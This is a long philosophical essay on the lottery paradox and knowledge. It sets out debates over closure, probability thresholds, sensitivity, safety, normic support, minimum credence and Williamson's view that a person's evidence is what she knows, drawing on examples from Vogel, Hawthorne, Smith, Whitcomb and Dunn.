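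The puzzle also arises outside lotteries. In *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?*, Vogel asks whether you know where your car is if you parked it on a city street a few hours ago and clearly remember the place. Most people would say yes. But thieves steal hundreds of cars every day, and many people would hesitate to say you know that nobody has stolen yours. Similarly, Hawthorne is inclined to say that he knows where he will be living in the summer, but not that he knows he will escape a fatal heart attack next week.

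Vogel explains why these cases resemble a lottery. A theft, like a win, would be unlikely but not abnormal. The statistics showing that it is unlikely are also a little evidence that it could happen. And because the tickets are alike, a person has no better reason to think that his own will lose than to think that any other will. Hawthorne calls a statement of this kind a lottery proposition, even if it is not about a lottery.

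The threshold view conflicts with ordinary judgments about this case. The man's being unable to afford the safari entails that he won't win the lottery, so his not winning is at least as probable as his being unable to afford it. Suppose he has a probability of 0.99 of being unable to afford the safari, because he might inherit money or find a better job, and a probability of 0.999999 of not winning the lottery. With a threshold of 0.9, both are probable enough for knowledge. With a threshold of 0.999, he can know that he won't win but not that he will be unable to afford the safari, which is the reverse of what people say.

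Speaks lists three possible responses: denying closure, denying that the man knows about the safari, and accepting that he knows he won't win. Contextualists offer another, which is that the standard for "know" shifts with the conversation.

### Denying closure

Rejecting multi-premise closure is not enough to solve the safari puzzle, because the man deduces that he won't win from a single statement. Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick rejected single-premise closure too. In Dretske's best-known example, a father at the zoo sees some striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras" and knows that they are zebras. Their being zebras entails that they are not mules cleverly disguised by the zoo. Dretske thought the father does not know that they are not disguised mules, because disguised mules would look exactly the same.

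Nozick's sensitivity condition gives a similar result for the safari. If the man could have afforded one, it would probably have been because he had a better job, and then he would not have believed he was too poor. So his belief about the safari is sensitive, unlike his belief that he won't win and the earlier belief about the 100-ticket lottery.

Vogel thinks that Dretske misdescribes the zoo example. The father knows that the animals are zebras only because he also knows something about zoos, for example that they normally show genuine animals and that disguising a mule would be a lot of trouble for little purpose. If a driver saw an identical-looking animal behind a fence on a ranch, it would be much less clear that he knew it was a zebra. The father's background knowledge is also good evidence that the animals are not disguised mules, so he knows this too, and the example does not refute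 closure. This is a good answer to the zebra example, but Vogel did not think it resolved the parked car example, where the background information includes the theft statistics.

Denying closure also creates a more general problem. "I can't afford a safari" is logically equivalent to "I can't afford a safari and I won't win a major prize", since the prize would pay for the trip. Presumably, a person who knows one of two equivalent statements, and sees that they are equivalent, knows the other, and a person who knows a conjunction knows each of its parts. Together these principles imply that a man who knows he can't afford a safari, and sees the equivalence, also knows he won't win the lottery. Anyone who denies this has to reject one of the principles. Nozick rejected the second. Dretske accepted both, so his position was inconsistent, as Alspector-Kelly points out.

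People who deny closure also have to make sense of sentences such as "I know that I can't afford a safari, but I don't know that I won't win the lottery". Alspector-Kelly suggests that the first person may make such sentences sound worse than they are. In his example, a husband and wife read in a posted timetable that their train leaves in half an hour. While she buys coffee, he confirms with the ticket agent that the timetable hasn't changed. He would happily say that his wife knows when the train leaves, but he might not say that she knows that the timetable is still correct, since only he checked.

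The example weakens the objection without removing it. Denying closure also doesn't help the threshold view, because a conclusion deduced from a single premise is always at least as probable as that premise. Anyone who thinks that the man knows about the safari but not about the lottery needs a different theory of knowledge.

### Denying both kinds of knowledge

If the man doesn't know that he won't win, and closure holds, then he doesn't know that he can't afford a safari. The same reasoning applies to the parked car and to plans for the summer. Almost any ordinary belief about the future, or about things out of sight, entails that some rare misfortune or stroke of luck does not occur, so hardly any such belief would be knowledge. Infallibilists of Climenhaga's kind accept this. For a fallibilist, accepting it means giving up most of the knowledge that fallibilism was meant to protect, because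 of a risk much smaller than many that people normally ignore.

### Accepting that you know your ticket will lose

The remaining option is that a person can know from the odds alone that her ticket will lose. Engel (2021), in *Lotteries, knowledge, and inconsistent belief*, considers a lottery with 13,983,816 tickets, in which each ticket has a probability of about 0.99999993 of losing. A player who has worked this out has an excellent reason to believe that she will lose, and Engel holds that if she believes it for that reason and does lose, she knew it all along. He keeps single-premise closure, so on his view the man in Hawthorne's example knows both that he can't afford a safari and that he won't win. But he rejects the conjunction principle, because seven independent claims with a probability of 0.9 each are more likely than not to include a falsehood.

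Anyone who holds that the lottery player knows her ticket will lose must explain why most people, including most philosophers, deny it. Engel's explanation is that they confuse knowing something with knowing that one knows it. The player can't tell by introspection whether she knows or only seems to know, because the winner has the same evidence and conviction. But her doubt about whether she knows does not show that she doesn't.

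Hill and Schechter argue that people are less reluctant than philosophers suppose to say that someone knows a lottery ticket will lose. In their example, Dan is working out whether he can afford a sailboat and wants to allow for the possibility that his ticket will win. His friend Jerry tells him to be serious, because they both know that he isn't going to win. Jerry's remark sounds natural.

Things are different if Dan is thinking of selling the ticket. Hawthorne gives an example of bad reasoning: the ticket will lose, so keeping it will bring nothing, but selling it will bring a penny, so it is better to sell. If people could use everything they know as a premise in deciding what to do, knowing that the ticket will lose would make this reasoning sound. Hill and Schechter answer that people can't always use what they know in this way. In their example, Jill has just seen someone in Providence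 who looked exactly like Jack and returned her wave with a smile. She rightly says she knows that Jack is not in New York, but she would not stake her children's lives on it. This is also a reply to Climenhaga, whose bet relied on the idea that people may act as though what they know is certain.

On Hill and Schechter's account, treating a very probable statement as certain is a shortcut that is acceptable when it doesn't affect the decision. It doesn't affect Dan's budget for the sailboat. But it would mislead someone deciding whether to sell her lottery ticket for a penny. With ten million tickets and a prize of $5 million, a ticket is worth 50 cents on average, fifty times the offer. A friend who told her "Your ticket will lose" would be concealing the one fact that matters to her, the ticket's small chance of winning. Hill and Schechter think people hesitate to say it for this reason,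 not because they don't know that the ticket will lose.

This explains the seller's case well, but not the newspaper case. Suppose the prize in the village raffle is $900. After Ines reads the report, her chance of having won is still about one in 9,000, so the ticket is worth about ten cents, again more than a penny. If people were reluctant only because a small chance can be relevant, they should be just as reluctant to say that Ines knows she has lost, but they don't seem to be. Engel's explanation doesn't account for the difference either, since Ines can't tell by introspection whether the paper has made a mistake. A defender of lottery knowledge could say that people forget about misprints, while a lottery makes everyone think about the chance of winning. That is plausible, but it is a psychological claim, and until it is established, the newspaper case remains the strongest evidence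 that probability alone doesn't determine what people know.

### Whitcomb's oracle

Whitcomb (2013), in *One Wage of Unknowability*, argues against the threshold view without relying on intuitions about lotteries. He starts with statements that may be true but that a particular person can't know, such as "The president is dead and Anna doesn't know it". If Anna knew this, she would know that the president is dead. But since whatever she knows is true, it would also be true that she doesn't know the president is dead. This is a contradiction, so Anna can't know the statement, though other people can.

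Suppose an oracle who is right 90 per cent of the time makes this statement to Anna, who knows how reliable the oracle is. Anna then has good evidence for the statement. Her evidence would be much better if the oracle were right 99.9999 per cent of the time, and it can be as strong as we like short of a guarantee. Whitcomb argues that the statement could still be true and that Anna could believe it for the right reasons, with no odd coincidence involved. She would then meet every condition of the threshold view, yet she can't know the statement. So no degree of support short of entailment is always enough for knowledge, even when the other conditions hold.

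One objection is that the two halves of the oracle's statement count against each other, since people usually hear when a president dies. Whitcomb replies that the same is true of "The president is dead but nobody assassinated him", and that this is no reason to distrust a reliable friend who says it. Another response is to limit the threshold view to statements the person can know. Whitcomb calls this ad hoc, because it removes the troublesome cases from the theory and changes nothing else.

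A better reply for a defender of the threshold view is that the case can't arise. Suppose the threshold is 0.999 and Anna believes an oracle who is right 99.9999 per cent of the time. The oracle's statement entails that the president is dead, so this is at least as probable on Anna's evidence as the whole statement. If the president is dead and Anna believes it on that evidence, then on the threshold view she knows it, and the oracle is wrong to say that she doesn't. By telling her, the oracle makes the statement false, much as you would by telling a man that there is a spider on his back and he has no idea.

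Whitcomb thinks the case is possible mainly because it resembles a lottery, in which a person has strong evidence for a truth without knowing it. Someone who agrees with Engel about lotteries won't accept that comparison. The oracle is a bigger problem for fallibilists who hold the usual view that lottery players don't know their ticket will lose. They can't treat lotteries as an isolated exception and keep the threshold for everything else.

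Whitcomb's argument is compatible with fallibilism, because it allows people to know things that their evidence does not entail, as the man with the wine bottle seems to. He advises fallibilists to keep the claim that such knowledge is possible and give up the idea that some amount of evidence is always enough. This gives evidence a smaller part in the theory of knowledge. He compares their position to that of a political philosopher who first says that justice requires only a fair amount of equality and respect for rights, and then has to admit that no amount of equality short of the maximum always brings justice, even when the state respects everyone's rights.

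## What else might knowledge require besides high probability?

Ines has read the village paper and seems to know that she has lost. The lottery player is less likely to be wrong but doesn't seem to know. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman drew attention to this kind of contrast in 1968, and Littlejohn and Dutant start from it in *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*. If both judgments are right, knowledge depends on something about the remaining risk other than its size. The main proposals compare what happened with other ways things could have gone, and they differ over which of these matter.

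### Sensitivity

Nozick's sensitivity condition, that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false, distinguishes the two women's beliefs. He added that the comparison should keep the person's way of forming the belief the same. The lottery player's belief fails this test, but Ines's passes. If Ines had won, the paper would almost certainly have printed her number, and she would not have believed that she had lost. The small chance of a misprint does not matter, because the test concerns only what would have happened if she had won.

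Besides conflicting with closure, the sensitivity condition rules out much ordinary knowledge about the future. In Ernest Sosa's example, someone in a tall building drops a bag of rubbish down the chute and seems to know that it will soon be in the basement. If the bag were not going to arrive, it would be because it had snagged on the way down, and he would still have believed that it would arrive. A defender of sensitivity could reply that he knows only that the bag will very probably arrive. But the same would then be true of most predictions, which is a serious problem for a condition meant to separate beliefs about lottery tickets from ordinary knowledge.

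Martin Smith's *What Else Justification Could Be* describes another difficulty for sensitivity. Bob has one ticket in a community lottery with 100 tickets and one in a national lottery with a million. He watches the community draw on television and hears somebody else's number, but the broadcast of the national draw is delayed. It seems reasonable for him to throw away the community ticket but not the national one. Sensitivity appears to explain this, since Bob would have heard a different number if he had won the community lottery. But suppose that Bob did win it, and the announcer hallucinated a different number. Bob's belief that he lost is then false and insensitive, yet it is just as reasonable for him to throw the ticket away. A defender can answer that sensitivity is a condition on knowledge and need not explain what is reasonable. Something else must then explain why Bob may treat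 the two tickets differently, and it might explain the difference in knowledge too.

### Relevant alternatives

Dretske's view that knowing requires excluding only the relevant possibilities of error, or relevant alternatives, leads to the same verdicts. Ines's evidence excludes the possibility that she won and the paper reported the result correctly. It doesn't exclude the possibility that she won and the paper misprinted the number, but that possibility is ordinarily irrelevant, like the possibility that the zebras at the zoo are disguised mules. The lottery player's evidence doesn't exclude her winning, which is a relevant alternative because some ticket has to win and hers is as likely to win as any other.

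The obvious objection is that this restates the two judgments without explaining them. Probability cannot determine which alternatives are relevant, because a misprint that hid a win for Ines is more probable than a win for the lottery player. Dretske answered that an alternative is relevant if it could really have come about in the circumstances, whatever the person believes. A misprint may not be a real possibility if the newspaper copies the number automatically from the organisers' records, but it may be one if the newspaper relies on a careless typist. Whether Ines knows that she has lost then depends on facts about the newspaper that she may never learn. Many philosophers would accept that consequence, but they still need an account of what could really have come about.

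### Safety

One such account uses the idea of a close possible world, one that differs only a little from the actual world. According to the safety condition, as Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio state it in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, a person knows that p only if there is no close possible world in which she falsely believes that p. More careful versions count only worlds in which she forms the belief in a similar way.

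To test whether a belief is sensitive, we consider the nearest worlds in which it is false, however remote they are. To test whether it is safe, we consider only close worlds. If the rubbish chute is wide and smooth, there may be no close world in which the bag snags, so the man can know that it will arrive. Similarly, if no zoo was at all inclined to disguise its mules, the father's belief that the animals are not disguised mules is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* notes that a safety condition allows people to know that radical sceptical hypotheses are false, and does not require us to give up closure.

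The belief that a lottery ticket will lose seems to be unsafe, however probable it is. Ochoa Echeverria (2024) explains in *Lotteries and the Roads to Knowledge Failure* that drawing a few different balls would change the winner, so there is a close world in which the player's ticket wins. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard uses safety to exclude beliefs that are true by luck, and cases like this led him to revise his definition. He first required a belief to be true in most close worlds, but the belief that a ticket will lose meets that condition. He then added that the belief must be true in all very close worlds.

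In the newspaper case, safety gives the usual verdict, that Ines knows she has lost, only if the paper checks its results carefully. For her to be wrong, she would have to have won the raffle and the paper would have to have misprinted the number. If the paper is careful, this is a larger departure from what happened than a few different balls being drawn. If it isn't, a typing error may be just as small a difference, and safety then implies that Ines doesn't know she has lost.

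Ochoa Echeverria also objects that lottery beliefs are unsafe only because of how people happen to run lotteries. In her example, a federation of planets awards one citizen a home on Planet Paradise every five thousand years. Each ticket number has as many digits as there are planets, and each planet chooses one digit by a vast and slow process. Planet Fungus, for instance, lets fungus grow across platforms of 16,000 square kilometres until a shape like a digit appears. Annie, a citizen, believes on the odds alone that her ticket will lose. It could win only if events on many planets went differently over thousands of years. That happens in no close possible world, so her belief is safe, but she seems no better placed to know that she will lose than an ordinary lottery player.

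A safety theorist can reply that only some kinds of similarity matter for knowledge, and that the scale of the machinery isn't one of them. This is reasonable, but as Ochoa Echeverria points out, it doesn't answer the objection until someone specifies which kinds do matter.

### Small risks that do not add up

Unlike high probability, safety is preserved when beliefs are combined. If each of the 500 claims in the historian's book is true in every close world, then no close world contains an error in the book, so the conjunction of all 500 claims is as safe as any one of them. The conjunction is still very improbable, as the preface paradox showed.

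In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson (2009) uses this difference to answer the lottery and preface paradoxes. He argues that philosophers need not choose between scepticism and giving up multi-premise closure, because safety depends on which worlds are close and not on probability. If the historian knows each of her claims, she can know their conjunction by deducing it, and in extreme cases a person can know something objectively improbable. This doesn't imply that every careful historian can know her book is free of errors. Safe beliefs are always true, because the actual world is close to itself, so if the book contains a mistake, she didn't know all of its claims.

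We often conclude that a child who is safe from the river, the road and the neighbour's dog is safe from all three, without multiplying any probabilities. But an insurer who covers a million such children expects some accidents, and the main objection to Williamson is based on the insurer's way of thinking about risk.

### Ten million marbles

On natural readings of quantum mechanics, there is a minute chance that a dropped marble will pass through the house without damaging it and land on the ground underneath. If every event with some chance of happening happened in a close world, nobody could know that a dropped marble would land on the floor. Safety theorists can deny that such unlikely events happen in close worlds. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio rely on the weaker principle that an event with a high chance of happening happens in some close world. This is harder to deny, since a washing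 machine with a high chance of breaking down, for example, could easily break down.

Suppose that ten million people each drop a marble, and that each marble has an independent one-in-a-million chance of passing through the floor. The real chance is far smaller, so a realistic example would need far more people. All the marbles land on the floor, but the chance of this was only about 1 in 22,000. Since at least one marble was very likely to pass through, the principle implies that there is a close world in which one does. In that world, its owner falsely believes that it will land on the floor, so her actual belief is not safe.

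All ten million people have the same evidence, so it would be arbitrary to say that only some of them know where their marbles will land. But if none of them knows, each has lost that knowledge merely because strangers were dropping marbles elsewhere. The argument doesn't depend on closure, because nobody combines the beliefs.

*Quantum probabilities and the conjunction principle* (2012) answers that the actual quantum probabilities are too small to support such scepticism. That may be right about marbles, but the argument works with any small independent chance, provided that enough people rely on it.

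Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio suggest that a safety theorist could require a belief to be true only in most close worlds. This makes it easier to know that a lottery ticket will lose, but it also counts some beliefs that are true by luck as knowledge. In their example, a pyromaniac expects a dry match of a reliable brand to light. Friction fails to light this one, but a freak burst of radiation does. Her belief is true, and true in most close worlds, but she did not know the match would light, just as the man with the stopped clock did not know the time.

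Another solution is to decide separately for each belief which worlds are close. Whether Suzy knows that her marble will land on the floor then depends only on worlds in which her marble behaves much as it actually does, even if a stranger's marble passes through a floor in some of them. Everyone can then know that her own marble will land, but someone who combined these beliefs would not know that every marble will land, so multi-premise closure fails.

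Williamson has to reject the principle itself. If somebody could know that none of the ten million marbles will pass through, then no close world contains one that does, even though the chance that at least one would was above 99.99 per cent. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio object that this breaks the connection between safety and danger that made the safety condition attractive, since a climb with a high chance of killing the climber is not safe.

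According to *A Landscape of Tensions*, 3:16 AM's report on Hawthorne's later discussion, safety is hard to refute by counterexample if nobody defines closeness independently of knowledge. Without such a definition, safety describes the structure of knowledge, but we can't use it to find out whether Ines knows. Judging closeness belief by belief seems better for anyone who already doubts multi-premise closure, because it keeps the ordinary link between safety and danger.

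Safety also has trouble with long chains of reasoning. Suppose Suzy makes a million deductions in a row, with one chance in a million of an unnoticed slip at each step. The chance of at least one slip is about 63 per cent, but she makes none. If each competent step preserves knowledge, she knows her conclusion. John cannot follow the reasoning, but he overhears the conclusion and believes it. He seems to know it no more than someone who consults an unreliable barometer that happens to be right. But his belief is true in the same worlds as hers, so if hers is safe, his is too. Something other than safety must explain why only Suzy knows.

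### Normic support

Smith's own theory starts from an example in which a computer picks its background colour at random, with a one-in-a-million chance of red and blue otherwise. Smith switches it on and leaves the room, knowing only the odds. Bruce, who doesn't know the odds, walks in and sees a blue screen. The probability that it is blue is higher on Smith's evidence than on Bruce's, because people sometimes hallucinate or misjudge colours in odd lighting. Yet Bruce is justified in believing the screen is blue, while Smith thinks he himself should say only that it very probably is.

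The difference is whether an error would need a special explanation. If the screen were red although Bruce seemed to see blue, there would have to be an explanation, such as a trick of the light, whereas the random number generator could have produced the red value without one, because no value needs more explanation than any other. Evidence normally supports a statement if, given that evidence, a special explanation would be needed for the statement to be false. In terms of possible worlds, the most normal worlds in which the evidence is true and the statement false must be less normal than the most normal worlds in which both are true.

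An outcome can be normal in this sense without being frequent. It can be normal for Tim to be home by six even if roadworks have delayed him every day this month, because only his late arrivals need explaining.

Smith holds that justification requires normic support, and so does any knowledge that depends on justification. Ines has this support because a win for her would mean that somebody at the paper had made a mistake, but the lottery player lacks it because her win would need no more explanation than anyone else's. The theory also explains why Bob may throw away his community ticket even when the announcer has hallucinated.

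Smith's *Between Probability and Certainty* uses the same distinction to explain a feature of legal evidence. Joe is one of a hundred people at a concert for which the organisers sold only one ticket. The probability that he is a gatecrasher is 99 per cent, yet in many jurisdictions a court would not find against him on this evidence. It could if a witness testified that she saw him climbing the fence, although witnesses are probably wrong more than 1 per cent of the time.

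One objection is that this standard would rule out too much ordinary knowledge. For example, people have only statistical grounds for believing that a healthy friend will not die of a heart attack next week. Smith replies that such a death would be abnormal and would need explaining, whereas a lottery win would not. He accepts that some ordinary beliefs may fail his test and should be qualified with "probably". The man who can't afford a safari seems to have such a belief if he holds a lottery ticket, because his belief entails that the ticket will lose.

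### A hundred coins

If somebody is about to toss 100 fair coins, most people are inclined to say that you may believe they won't all land heads. Any particular jumbled sequence of heads and tails is just as improbable, at 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, but people are less inclined to believe in advance that it won't occur, since some sequence has to. In *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, Smith compares the probabilist view, which accepts any belief whose probability is above a threshold, with his own theory and that of Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow.

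| Belief about the 100 coins | Probability | Probabilist, threshold 0.9 | Normic theory | Goodman and Salow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They will not all land heads | 1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰ | Justified | Not justified | Justified |
| They will not land in one given jumbled sequence with 50 heads | 1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰ | Justified | Not justified | Not justified |
| Between 42 and 58 will land heads | 0.911 | Justified | Not justified | Justified |
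| At least 44 will land heads | 0.903 | Justified | Not justified | Not justified |
| The number of heads will not be exactly 50 | 0.920 | Justified | Not justified | Not justified |

The probabilist's answers are consistent but odd. You may believe that there will be between 42 and 58 heads, at least 44, and not exactly 50, though you have no more reason to choose these predictions than many other sets. On the normic theory, no sequence needs more explanation than any other, so you may believe only that 100 heads is very improbable.

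Goodman and Salow's answers are closest to what most people would say. They group the sequences by number of heads and count a sequence as more normal if its group is larger. About 10²⁹ sequences contain 50 heads, and only one contains 100. With a threshold of 0.9, the sequences with 42 to 58 heads are normal enough to take seriously, and you may believe whatever is true in all of them.

Smith objects that following Goodman and Salow's theory would lead people to make bad choices. Suppose that the coins decide a lottery, with one ticket for each possible sequence. Your ticket's sequence has 59 heads and Bruce's has 58. On their theory, you may believe that your ticket will lose but not that his will, so it seems rational to pay Bruce to swap, even though both tickets are equally likely to win.

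He also imagines finding a yellow dot on one side of each coin, sometimes heads and sometimes tails. The sequence in which every dot shows might then be a jumbled mix of heads and tails. If you may believe that there will be between 42 and 58 heads, it seems you may now also believe that between 42 and 58 yellow dots will show, so finding the dots lets you form a new belief about how the coins will land, even though the dots have no effect on them. With enough colours of dot, such beliefs can contradict each other.

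Goodman and Salow can reply that justification depends on the question under discussion. If the question is how many heads there will be, you may believe the number will be between 42 and 58. If it is how many heads and how many yellow dots there will be, and half the dots are on heads sides, the range widens to between 40 and 60. This makes the treatment of dots less arbitrary but doesn't solve the problem of the tickets, since whether you should pay Bruce to swap can't depend on which question somebody has raised.

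The normic theory also faces an objection. Many small random disturbances affect a weighing scale, and their combined effect follows much the same bell curve as the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. Goodman and Salow ask how you can justifiably believe that a reading is near the true weight if you can't justifiably believe that the coins will land near 50 heads. Smith answers that a scale has a function, so a large error means that it isn't working properly, which needs explaining, whereas 100 coins that all land heads have not malfunctioned.

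This answer works for scales, but not for a case that Smith raises. A cat is in a sealed box, which will fill with lethal gas if the 100 coins land in one specified sequence. Otherwise the cat goes free. On the normic theory, you are not permitted to believe after the toss that the cat is alive, although it is much more likely to have died of natural causes in the meantime than from the gas. Smith points out that Goodman and Salow reach the same verdict if the specified sequence is jumbled. Only the probabilist permits you to believe that the cat is alive.

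Goodman and Salow also object that, on the normic theory, no run of heads could justify the belief that a coin has two heads. Smith denies that people come to believe in laws of nature in this way. But drawing from the urn with replacement is like tossing the coin. One white ball could go undrawn however many draws there were, without anything abnormal happening, so on his theory the player should never believe outright that all the balls are black. Smith still tentatively thinks his answer has the best balance of advantages and drawbacks, but he doesn't regard the puzzle as solved.

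### Two challenges to normic support

Littlejohn and Dutant accept the contrast between lotteries and newspapers but think that Smith gives normality the wrong role. In one example, an eye doctor shows you a long series of clear letters and numbers, and you name each one. She then tells you that you made only one mistake. It seems that you are still justified in believing each of your answers, and also in believing the doctor, but these beliefs can't all be true. On the normic theory, everything you are justified in believing is true in the most normal worlds that fit your evidence, so your justified beliefs can't contradict each other.

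Smith can deal with the historian's book, because her reason for expecting a mistake is only statistical and doesn't normically support the belief that there is one. The doctor's report is different, because if it were false, that would need explaining. Smith could say that you are no longer justified in believing some of your answers, but then he would have to distinguish between answers that seem exactly alike to you.

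He could instead say that you are no longer justified in believing any of them. But by the same reasoning, a judge who learned from a well-informed source that exactly one of her many convictions was mistaken would not be justified in believing that any particular defendant was guilty. If she had to release them all, testimony would lose the advantage over statistics that it had in Joe's case.

The other challenge concerns statements such as "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do", which it seems nobody could be justified in believing. Suppose your evidence normally supports p but doesn't support the claim that you know p. Then in some of the most normal worlds that fit your evidence, p is true and you don't know it. If you then learn that you don't know p, p is still true in the most normal worlds that remain, so your evidence supports "p, but I don't know that p". A defender of Smith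 could reply that people seldom learn the bare fact that they don't know something. They usually learn a reason why they don't know it, such as odd lighting, and this removes the support for p. That makes the problem rarer, but the theory still permits the belief in the remaining cases.

Littlejohn and Dutant propose to make normality a condition on knowledge: a person knows something if the basis of her belief would lead her only to true beliefs in any situation at least as normal as her own. They then define justification in terms of knowledge. On one option, a belief is justified if somebody in the same internal state could have knowledge. You could have known each of your answers in the eye test, so you are justified in believing each of them. Nobody could know "p, but I don't know that p", so nobody is justified in believing it. The lottery player is still not justified in believing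 that she will lose, because she could never know this from the odds. The drawback of this option is that a person's justified beliefs can be jointly inconsistent, as Kyburg allowed.

### A minimum of confidence

All these proposals concern how a belief relates to the facts or the evidence, not how confident the believer is. Roeber argues in *Is Every Theory of Knowledge False?* that this puts the leading theories of knowledge in conflict with most epistemologists' assumption that a person can know something with a credence below 1 but not below 0.5.

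Suppose knowledge requires an exact minimum credence, say 0.8. Kim tells Tom and Jerry that she has asthma, and both believe her. Their evidence supports a credence of exactly 0.8, but Tom is overconfident, at 0.81, and Jerry is underconfident, at 0.79. They are alike in every other way that matters. Tom knows that Kim has asthma, but Jerry doesn't, because his credence is below the minimum. Yet Jerry's belief is also true, rests on the same evidence, came from an equally reliable process and is equally safe. If Tom's belief is sensitive, so is Jerry's. A theory that defines knowledge by such features can't explain why only Tom knows. If the minimum is vague, both may know, but Jerry is still nearer to not knowing, and the same theories can't explain that either.

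One possible reply is that low confidence prevents knowledge only by preventing belief. On this view, Jerry is closer to not knowing only because he is closer to not believing. Roeber answers that people can believe things they think improbable. He imagines a man who gives asthma a probability of 0.4 and each of three other conditions 0.2. The man concludes that Kim has asthma because it is twice as likely as any of the others. He recommends an inhaler and insists that she has asthma, while agreeing that she probably doesn't. If this counts as belief, then on the proposed view a credence of 0.4 doesn't prevent knowledge, and a person could know something he considered improbable.

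The argument depends on whether the man believes that Kim has asthma or is only making his best guess. Roeber thinks the man does believe it, though irrationally, because he is sincere and wants to find the truth. Most people would probably call it a guess until they heard him insist. Even if Roeber is right, safety, sensitivity and normic support may still be necessary for knowledge, because his argument shows only that they are not enough. He tentatively concludes that philosophers should revise their theories or find new ones. The simplest revision would be to add a minimum credence as a separate condition. This would bring back a threshold, but for the believer's confidence rather than the strength of her evidence.

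## Does knowing something give it probability 1?

Safety and normic support are attempts to explain why Ines knows that she has lost while a lottery player with better odds doesn't. Williamson also holds that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows, so whatever she knows has probability 1 on her evidence, even if she isn't certain of it. This probability-1 view is a milder infallibilism than Descartes's or Climenhaga's, because Williamson wants it to leave people with most of the knowledge they think they have.

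### Evidence as knowledge

In *E = K, but what about R?*, Williamson starts from what people use evidence for. They rule out hypotheses inconsistent with it, look for hypotheses that explain it, and conditionalize on it to find out how probable a hypothesis is. For each of these purposes, the evidence has to be a true statement. A detective whose evidence included a falsehood, for example, would have to rule out some true hypotheses.

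A truth that nobody has discovered is no use as evidence, so the person must also have access to it, and Williamson thinks the obvious kind of access is knowledge. He sees no reason to count only special kinds of knowledge as evidence, such as what someone learns by looking. The evidence that the Holocaust took place consists of publicly available historical facts. If evidence were how things seem to a person, or what he takes for granted, a Holocaust denier with a consistent and blinkered outlook might have good evidence for his claim. *Evidence and Inference* also concludes that evidence is knowledge, starting from the idea that evidence is whatever allows us to make inferences that extend our knowledge.

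Let K be the conjunction of everything that someone knows, and let P_prior be a starting distribution of probabilities, before any evidence. The evidential probability of a hypothesis h for her is then P_prior(h | K). If she knows that p, then p is already one of the statements in K, so "p and K" is equivalent to K. Provided that K has a positive prior probability:

P_prior(p | K) = P_prior(p and K) / P_prior(K) = P_prior(K) / P_prior(K) = 1

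The result holds for everything she knows, however she came to know it. True evidence can still make a falsehood probable, as when somebody skilfully frames an innocent woman for a crime.

This changes the figures in the newspaper case. The calculation that gave Ines a 0.9999 probability of having lost counted only the odds and the printed number as her evidence. If she knows that she has lost, that fact is part of her evidence too, so its probability is 1, which is higher than the lottery player's unchanged 0.999999 probability of losing. But the figures don't explain why Ines knows and the other woman doesn't. We have to settle that, perhaps by considering whether their beliefs are safe, before we can work out the probabilities.

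### Losing probability 1

Under standard conditionalization, a statement that reaches probability 1 stays there. On Williamson's view its probability can fall again, because people can lose knowledge. To find a person's probabilities at any moment, we conditionalize the prior distribution on everything she knows at that moment. This gives the same answer as conditionalizing yesterday's probabilities on what she has learned since, but the answers can differ if she has also forgotten something.

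Suppose the player knows that she has drawn 688 black balls in a row from the urn, returning each one. "The 600th ball was black" has probability 1 for her, and the hypothesis that all the balls are black has probability 0.999. A year later she remembers only the first 458 draws. The probability of the hypothesis falls to 0.990, and the probability of "the 600th ball was black" falls from 1 to about 0.9999.

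Suppose instead that the player finds in daylight that the fortieth ball was navy blue. She never knew that it was black, because it wasn't, so on Williamson's view that claim was never part of her evidence and never had probability 1. The drawback is that she was wrong about what her evidence was. Williamson accepts that people often can't tell what their evidence includes, but he thinks rival theories have the same problem. If evidence consisted only of what people introspect, they would still make mistakes about it, since inner life is fleeting and hard to describe.

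### Dunn's objection

In an example from the philosopher Jeffrey Dunn, somebody wakes up, sees light filtering through the curtains and concludes that the sun has risen. Dunn argued in 2014 that Williamson's theory contradicts itself about such inferences. Williamson sets out the argument and replies to it in *Knowledge-First Inferential Evidence*.

Let E be "light is coming through the curtains" and A be "the sun has risen". In Dunn's illustrative figures, E and A each start with a probability of 0.5, and the probability of A given E is 0.9. If someone learns E and loses no knowledge, her probabilities change by conditionalization, so A should rise to 0.9. But if she comes to know A by inferring it from E, then A is part of her evidence and has probability 1, and it can't have both probabilities. The same reasoning applies to every inductive conclusion, because Dunn defines an inductive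 inference as one whose conclusion had a probability below 1 given the evidence. Williamson would then have to deny that induction gives knowledge, which he doesn't want to do.

Williamson answers that inference takes time, especially just after waking. Dunn's argument conflates the moment when she learns E with the later moment when she concludes that A.

| Moment | What she knows | Probability of E | Probability of A |
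|---|---|---|---|
| Before she sees the light | Neither E nor A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| When she has seen the light | E | 1 | 0.9 |
| When she has concluded that the sun has risen | E and A | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, she may not have thought about the sun at all. Her evidential probability for A has risen to 0.9 because she now knows E. When she infers A and thereby knows it, her evidence grows again and the probability of A rises to 1. If she infers A at the moment she sees the light, there is no middle stage. Either way, A never has two probabilities at once.

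Dunn had considered a similar story and called the change from 0.9 to 1 "completely mysterious", since E had already had its effect and nothing new had come in from outside. Williamson replies that new evidence need not come from outside. In his example, he sees a woman who looks vaguely familiar, and some minutes after leaving he realises that she was John's sister. He now knows that John's sister was there, though he has seen nothing more. People recognise faces through subtle cues they aren't conscious of, so what he saw need not have given that conclusion probability 1 before he recognised her. Jeffrey made a similar point about recognising an actor's voice, but his listener ended up only 90 per cent sure that it was Gielgud.

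If Williamson could have worked out beforehand that anyone who looked exactly like that would be John's sister, the conclusion would have had probability 1 given what he saw, and there would have been no gap to explain. But he argues that people often can't imagine a face in enough detail to do this, and that their ability to recognise people may be less reliable when they are only imagining them.

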